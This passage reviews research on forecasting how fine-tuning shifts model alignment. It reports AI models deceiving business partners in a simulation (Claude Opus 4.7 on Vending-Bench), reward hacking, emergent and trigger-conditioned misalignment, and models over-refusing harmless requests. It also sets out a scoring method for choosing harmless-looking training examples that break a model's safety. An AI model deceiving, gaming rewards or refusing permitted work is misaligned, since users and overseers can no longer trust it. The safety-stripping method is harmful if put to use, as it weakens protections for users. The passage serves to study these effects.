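Some of the datasets contain subtle examples of one failure, such as business advice that flatters the user. Others contain harmless questions and answers, or real post-training data in which 0% to 50% of the examples are bad. To measure each failure, the researchers gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per question.

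The correct forecast is "yes" only if the misaligned option became significantly more common and the average increase passed a threshold:

threshold = average change after harmless training + K × standard deviation of those changes

The researchers estimated the average and standard deviation from six harmless datasets. They chose K separately for each model so that harmless training would rarely pass. This addresses the problem with ordinary data in the first collection of surprising datasets.

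The main test has 426 questions about the five most capable models and about datasets that the researchers had set aside. The answer was "yes" for 22% of the questions. AUC here measures how well the forecasts rank "yes" cases above "no" cases. As before, guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each model predicting its own change | 0.448 |
| Best leading model given 100 training examples (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
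| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often each failure usually rises, without reading the data | 0.713 |
| Leading models also shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Combined forecaster | 0.801 |

Knowing which failures usually rise was more useful than asking any of the 17 leading models to read the data.

### What reading the data adds

For the combined forecaster, a language model inspects the dataset and writes a short report. Another model then scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression combines four numbers: how often the failure usually rises (a), the data's score for that failure (c), its highest score for any failure (m), and the model's starting rate (s). Each is in standard deviations from its average:

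log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96a − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19s

The probability is about 12% if all four are average, and about 48% if the data's two scores, c and m, are each one standard deviation above average.

The two data scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression gives one a large positive weight and corrects it with a negative weight on the other, c. The minus sign before c therefore does not mean that data showing a failure makes that failure less likely. Leaving out c made the forecasts slightly better.

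Reading the data mainly helps to identify dangerous datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets for a single failure, its usual frequency didn't help, because it is the same for every dataset. Including the data scores gave an AUC of 0.80. But when they ranked the failures for a single dataset, the other two numbers already gave an AUC of 0.84, and the data scores added almost nothing.

Only the starting rate depends on the model, and its effect is small. The forecaster would therefore make similar predictions for two models even if the same training moved them in opposite directions, as in *CapTrack*. The researchers say the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

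### Falls that count as "no"

The benchmark does not test whether forecasters can predict a fall in a failure rate. Chen and colleagues write that a decrease "is not what we are forecasting", so falls and unchanged rates both count as "no". A forecaster could give 3% for sycophancy whether the data would leave it unchanged or nearly eliminate it.

The forecasts do have a fixed direction, though, and a rise is always bad because all 16 behaviours are failures. The list includes both complying with dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones, which avoids the ambiguity of a single refusal score. But the forecasts would show a developer only the bad half of a trade-off. For example, DPO on Dolci made models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests. A perfect forecaster on this benchmark would predict the increase in harmful compliance but would not distinguish the improvement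 on harmless requests from no change.

The researchers could relabel their existing results as rises, falls and no clear change without training more models. There might not be many clear falls, because the models chose the misaligned option only about 3% of the time before training. The researchers had removed questions on which leading models often chose it. A fair test of direction would need questions on which models choose the misaligned option more often before training.

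Chen and colleagues also ignored falls when they tested whether forecasts can help clean training data. They measured the harm from training as:

added misalignment = average of max(0, rate after training − rate before training)

If one failure rises by 4 points and another falls by 4, the result is 2, although the average change is zero.

They used forecasts to choose 244 of 1,000 examples to remove from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The table compares this with random removal, giving the added misalignment in percentage points for the three models with measurable changes.

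| Model | All data | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged examples helped all three models, but removing random examples helped GPT-4.1 more. The researchers also had another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and found no clear difference between removing the flagged examples and keeping all the data. Multiple-choice answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the trained models behave in conversation.

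### Forecasts of other training results

In other tests, language models forecast how well training will work. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) is about predicting the measurements that developers log during a training run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned on past outcomes are best at picking the better of two research ideas. Fine-tuning also raised an open model's AUC from 0.553 to 0.682 in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

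Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested language models and human experts on this kind of comparison in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The forecaster sees two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and predicts which will score better on a set of benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs from conference papers published after the base model's training data ends.

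The same format could work for side effects. A forecaster would read two datasets and say which one will leave the model refusing more harmful requests. If the order of the datasets is random, knowing that refusals usually fall doesn't help the forecaster. But the forecast would only rank the two datasets, and even the better one might make the model refuse harmful requests less often than before.

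## When a forecast without direction misleads about safety

The questions in *Alignment Forecasting* are only about whether a bad behaviour will become more common, so the direction is fixed in advance. An unsigned forecast can be as informative as a signed one if the direction is already clear for some other reason.

The simplest case is a score that starts near its minimum or maximum, which can move far in only one direction. For any score between 0% and 100%:

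- If the change is larger than the starting score, the score must rise.
- If the change is larger than 100% minus the starting score, the score must fall.

If a model complies with 40% of harmful requests, a 10-point change could lower that rate to 30% or raise it to 50%. The rule also requires a forecast in percentage points, which STS can't produce without results from trained models.

Earlier results can suggest a direction too, though less reliably. After training on LIMO, nearly every score fell in the STS experiments, but every category improved in the larger Qwen model that Harmon and colleagues tested.

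Direction matters less when a forecast is used only to decide what to test. Suppose testers have time to check 10 behaviours out of 200. With a good ranking by size, they can check the 10 largest changes and learn the direction of each from the tests. But if half of those changes are improvements, they will have checked only five declines, when a forecast that included direction would have let them check ten.

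### Choosing data by the size of its gradient

An unsigned score can be very good at finding dangerous training data. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, took the position of an attacker who wants to weaken a model's safety using only harmless-looking examples. They started from Self-Inf, a score that multiplies an example's gradient g by itself:

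Self-Inf = g · g = (length of the gradient)²

TracIn compares a training example with a test example by taking the dot product of their gradients. Here both are the same example, so the score can never be negative. Examples with gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both score 25, although they push every parameter in opposite directions. A high score means only that the example is unusual for the model.

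More than 90% of the examples with the highest scores had very short answers. Training on them weakened the model's safety, but it also taught the model to give very short replies, which limited the harm it could do. Guan and colleagues therefore added the length of the answer to the score:

Self-Inf-N = log(Self-Inf + 1) + log(answer length in tokens + 1)

With natural logarithms, an example with a Self-Inf of 99 and a 3-token answer scores about 6.0, and one with a Self-Inf of 30 and a 120-token answer scores about 8.2.

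The researchers removed anything openly harmful from two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest scores. GPT-4 rated the model's responses to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. A separate test measured how useful the model was in general.

| Training data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | Usefulness, Alpaca | Usefulness, Dolly |
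|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 | 3.92 | 3.36 |
| 100 examples chosen by Self-Inf-N | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.85 | 3.48 |
| 100 examples most like harmful data and least like safe data | 3.52 | 3.40 | 4.06 | 4.01 |

Before training, the model scored 1.18 for harmfulness and 5.40 for usefulness. Training on openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness score to 3.55, and training on harmless-looking examples raised it by about as much.

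The method in the last row uses information about direction, since it compares each example with both harmful and safe data. It did slightly better than Self-Inf-N on Alpaca and slightly worse on Dolly, so the extra information gave no clear advantage in this experiment.

Examples chosen with the 7B model also weakened the larger 13B and 70B Llama 2 models and several models from other families. Toxicity detectors flagged few of these examples. A developer could use the same score to find examples worth inspecting before training.

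The score works here because the data contains little that would make the model safer. In a dataset with many refusals, a refusal that the model was unlikely to produce could also have a large gradient and a high score. A developer who removed everything with a high score might throw away useful safety data.

### Whether a safe model can only get worse

A natural explanation is that a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has little room to improve. Llama 2 started at 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, so its harmfulness score could fall by at most 0.18 but rise by up to 3.82.

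That explains the direction of any large change, but not its cause. Training on 100 random examples made the model much less useful but hardly affected its harmfulness. On Alpaca, usefulness fell further with the random examples than with the selected ones. General damage to the model was therefore not enough to make it unsafe.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests this explanation by changing the parameters at random. Ordinary instruction training on a multilingual model raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, as measured by a "guard" model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The researchers then made two random changes to the original model, each as large as the change from training in every part of the network. One moved the rate by +0.3 points and the other by −0.3, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

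Two other results count against general damage. Applying only a quarter of the real update raised the unsafe rate by 4.0 points on average, with no detectable loss of performance on the task. In another experiment, training on news summaries made the model clearly better at summarising, but the unsafe rate rose by 4.5 points. So a safe starting point limits which way the score can move, but how far it moves depends on which parameters training changes and how.

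Safety can also be more fragile than other skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), no attacks initially succeeded against two safety-trained versions of a Llama 3 model. After both were fine-tuned on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time against one and 59.6% against the other. Two other abilities the researchers had taught the models, including answering science questions, declined far less.

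This appears to conflict with Guan and colleagues' finding that 100 random Alpaca examples had almost no effect on Llama 2. The studies used different models and measures of harm, so a small harmless dataset that was safe for one model may not be safe for another.

"Always less safe" is often a good forecast for fine-tuned guard models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning guard models on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate rose on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 13.0 percentage points.

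The forecast is less reliable for a model that still has room to improve. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school maths problems. By the end of training, its rate of harmful answers was well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, but higher than the starting model's on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. The measured direction of the safety change therefore depended on which benchmark was used.

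### Insecure code with and without a reason

The purpose of a training answer can affect a model's behavior more than the answer's content does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws, without warning users, who had asked for ordinary Python code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

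They also trained models on a second dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These models showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. A plausible reason is that secretly inserting a flaw suggests bad intentions, whereas supplying one to a teacher who asks for it does not. The model would therefore learn about the assistant's character from the first dataset, as well as about code.

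*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. A test of code security would therefore have shown similar changes from both datasets and missed the difference in general behaviour.

A score based only on the answers probably wouldn't distinguish the two datasets either, because both contain the same kind of code. The datasets differ in how much they change general behaviour, not in the direction of the change. One caused broad misalignment, and the other caused none that the original tests could detect. A perfect forecast of size would therefore distinguish them, but a measure of how much insecure code the data contains would not.

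### Side effects that appear only in some contexts

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea on purpose. During training, developers add an instruction to the prompts, asking for or permitting the bad behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training should change the model's behaviour less elsewhere.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work instead of doing the task properly. Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. Inoculation prompting here means telling the model that reward hacking is allowed, and Anthropic has used it in the reinforcement learning of its production models. The study also found that later training on human feedback could leave a model misaligned in some contexts but not in others.

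In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern after several treatments meant to prevent emergent misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first normally and then with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a Python template.

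| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, normal prompt | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The harmless data had hidden most of the misalignment instead of removing it. The models could also remain misaligned on coding-related prompts after training on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations.

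The trigger can also be an everyday topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. It prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but repeating the training instruction brought some of it back, as did harmless instructions with a similar form, even if they had the opposite meaning. For models trained on the teaching data, a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class also brought back a little misalignment, according to *Inoculation Prompting*.

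With the Python template, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data. But when the researchers offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the rate rose and then fell as that share increased. They trained six models at several of the mixtures and concluded that noise could not explain the reversal. The direction of an effect can differ between two questions about the same behaviour, even with the same training data.

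### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Pretraining provides a clearer example of opposite directions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems makes it behave better or worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added artificial documents equal to about 1% of the training data.

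Both sets of documents described AIs in the same kinds of situation, such as designing a successor or facing a shutdown. The AI chose a safe action in one set and a dangerous one in the other. The researchers then described similar situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the dangerous one.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
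|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI and those about aligned AI both concern AI safety, so a score that measures only the subject of the data would treat them alike. An accurate forecast of size would be even more misleading. In the situations the documents covered, those about misaligned AI changed the result by 6 points and those about aligned AI changed it by 36. A monitor that blocked any data that caused a change above 10 points would block the documents that made the model safer and let through the ones that made it more dangerous.

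The direction of the effect also changed after further training. After Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about misaligned AI chose dangerous actions less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that learning a bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. The model trained on text about aligned AI became slightly less safe during post-training, although it remained the safest of the four.

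Olmo's values also rose and fell between stages of training, so a forecast for one stage may have the wrong sign for the finished model.

### Business training and honesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Commercial models can also change in an unwelcome direction as a side effect of training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that might try to exploit it. The company later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

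The behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had used deceptive business practices in the simulation. One of those two was the earlier Opus 4.6, so the business training may not have been the only cause.

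Anthropic says it made the discovery by monitoring how different kinds of training affect alignment, but it gives no figure for how much dishonesty the business training caused. Ye and colleagues write that Opus 4.7 was already in use by then.

Anthropic left this training out of the next model, Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found no clear cases of the same conduct. But the new model was worse at business, falling for scams more easily and negotiating less favourable deals. The table shows the final bank balance at two settings for how much the model reasons.

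| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

The missing training doesn't explain all of the difference. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of working memory sooner and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the compression discarded useful information.

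A forecast of "a large change in how the model deals with other businesses" would have been correct for Opus 4.7. Its developers wanted such a change, so they might have taken the forecast as a sign that the training would work. A useful warning would have had to predict that bargaining skill would improve but honesty would decline.

### Character traits that change together

Developers also train models to have a particular character, which can change other traits in unexpected directions. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) examines 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a "constitution", a list of statements describing a trait such as humour, sarcasm or goodness. The training used DPO, with chosen responses from a model that followed the constitution and rejected responses from the original Qwen model. Each version then went through SFT on its own reflections.

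Language models then compared the versions' answers to moral dilemmas and judged which fitted each constitution better. The results are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess:

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(number of models × model's share of the judges' trust)

A gain of 140 points therefore means that a model's share is about 2.2 times as large as the original model's.

Training usually strengthened the intended trait, by an average of 156 points. But the model trained on sarcasm also gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on misalignment. Few people reading the sarcasm constitution would have predicted this, because it looks fairly harmless.

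The goodness rating fell in all ten models trained on other traits, even the one trained to be loving. The paper explains that Qwen had already learned to be helpful and harmless, and further training could easily disturb this. This resembles the argument that a safe model can only get worse, but the rating had room to rise, since several system prompts raised it above the original level. One of these prompts told the model to be misaligned, and the rating rose because the model refused and the judges counted the refusal as good behaviour.

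Prompting was also a poor guide to the direction of training effects. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the mathematical rating by 223 points, but putting the same constitution in the system prompt lowered it by 26. The link between sarcasm and misalignment also disappeared when the sarcasm came from a prompt, apparently because the judges saw it as an obvious performance.

These ratings come from one base model, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge of misalignment. *Context Awareness* describes a related experiment that further fine-tuned character-trained models on data known to cause emergent misalignment. With Qwen, all 11 kinds of character training, including sarcasm, reduced the rate of critically misaligned answers, but with Llama 3.1 8B, sarcasm training made misalignment much worse.

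### Two datasets with the same score

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, refusal training also made models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so more refusals are not always an improvement. But Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 both cooperates less with misuse and refuses fewer reasonable requests than Opus 4.7, although the two models differ in much more than one training run.

In this invented example, a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless requests that resemble them. Its developer wants it to refuse at least 60% of the harmful requests and no more than 20% of the harmless ones. The developer is considering two training datasets, A and B. A tool that predicts the size of a change but not its direction correctly predicts that each dataset will change the refusal rate on harmful requests by 12 percentage points. Adding refusal examples to either dataset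 raises the refusal rate by 15 points on harmful requests and 10 points on harmless ones.

| Training data | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless look-alikes | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| Dataset A with refusal examples | 87% | 26% | No |
| Dataset B | 48% | 6% | No |
| Dataset B with refusal examples | 63% | 16% | Yes |

The right decision is to add refusal examples to B but not to A. A developer who sees only the unsigned score has to treat both datasets alike, and will make the wrong decision for one of them. Adding data to whichever domains have the highest STS has the same problem.

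The refusal examples may not work as expected either. Guan and colleagues added small amounts of safety data from two sources to their harmless-looking examples. As few as five safety examples reduced harmfulness. Adding more from one source reduced it further, but adding more from the other could raise it slightly. They suspect that most answers in the first source refuse explicitly, while many in the second are neutral.

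### When a small training run is worth its cost

The developer could find the sign by training on a small sample of each dataset first. Suppose that either mistake, adding refusal examples to A or leaving them out of B, costs the same, and that the trial is equally accurate for rises and falls. Then:

value of the trial = (accuracy of the trial − accuracy of the best guess without it) × cost of a mistake

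If refusals are equally likely to rise or fall, the best guess is right 50% of the time. If a mistake costs $100,000, a trial that is right 90% of the time is then worth up to $40,000. But if 95% of similar datasets lower refusals, always guessing a fall is more accurate than the trial, so the trial is worth nothing. The majority-sign baseline, which always guesses the more common direction, therefore helps in deciding whether to pay for more information, as well as in judging forecasts.

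The calculation changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose rises and falls in refusals are equally likely, missing a fall costs $200,000, and adding unnecessary refusal examples costs $20,000.

| Policy | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Always add refusal examples | 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 |
| Follow a trial that is right 90% of the time | 0.05 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 = $11,000 |
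| Follow a trial that is right 98% of the time | 0.01 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,200 |

The 90% trial doesn't help because its rare mistakes are too expensive. The developer would do better to add refusal examples to both datasets and accept some unnecessary refusals. The 98% trial would be worth up to $7,800.

Measuring a 12-point change is fairly easy. With 200 independent test prompts before and after the trial, chance would reverse the sign less than 1% of the time. Knowing whether the full training run will have the same effect is harder. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup led to surprisingly large differences in safety results. A single small trial could therefore be misleading even with thousands of test prompts.

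Ye and colleagues' datasets had about 150 examples each, and many of the side effects found in a small model also appeared in models of other sizes and families. This is encouraging for small trials, but every effect in the collection was an increase, so it gives no evidence about whether decreases transfer. In *CapTrack*, some changes reversed direction between models, which suggests that a developer who cares about direction should run the trial on the model they intend to train, with several random seeds.

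### Whether testing can supply the sign

The best argument for tools that predict a change but not its direction is that they cost much less than a training run and can reduce hundreds of possible side effects to a few worth measuring. A test can then show the direction more reliably than any current forecast.

A forecast without a direction may also do less harm than one that gets the direction wrong. A developer who trusted the mistaken forecast that DPO on HH-Harmless would make Olmo safer might have skipped the safety tests, whereas a forecast of "a large change in safety" would have been a reason to run them.

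But a test can show the direction of a change only if it covers the context in which the behaviour changes. Suppose a developer has trained GPT-4o on the mixture with 20% insecure code and tests it on 800 prompts, eight of which use the Python template. At a misalignment rate of 22.3% on those eight, about two answers would be misaligned, or 0.2% of the total, and the developer could easily dismiss them as noise. A forecast that named only "honesty" or "harmful advice" would not lead the developer to test more prompts with that template. Other narrow effects, such as the flattery on physics questions after DPO on Dolci, are just as easy to miss.

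Testers can improve their chances by writing some prompts that resemble the training data. For a model trained on insecure code, they can ask ordinary questions in a coding format. For one trained on the poisoned recipes, they can ask about fishing trips and seafood dinners. Testers need access to the data and a guess about which of its features might act as a trigger, but they don't need a forecast of the direction of change.

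Developers also need the result before they make the decision it should inform. They can still cancel a release after testing the finished model, but by then they have already paid for training. A small trial can give a result earlier if the developer has time to run one. If, as Ye and colleagues write, the effect of the business training on Opus 4.7 was discovered after deployment, the finding came too late to protect that model's first users, but Anthropic could still use it when training Opus 4.8.
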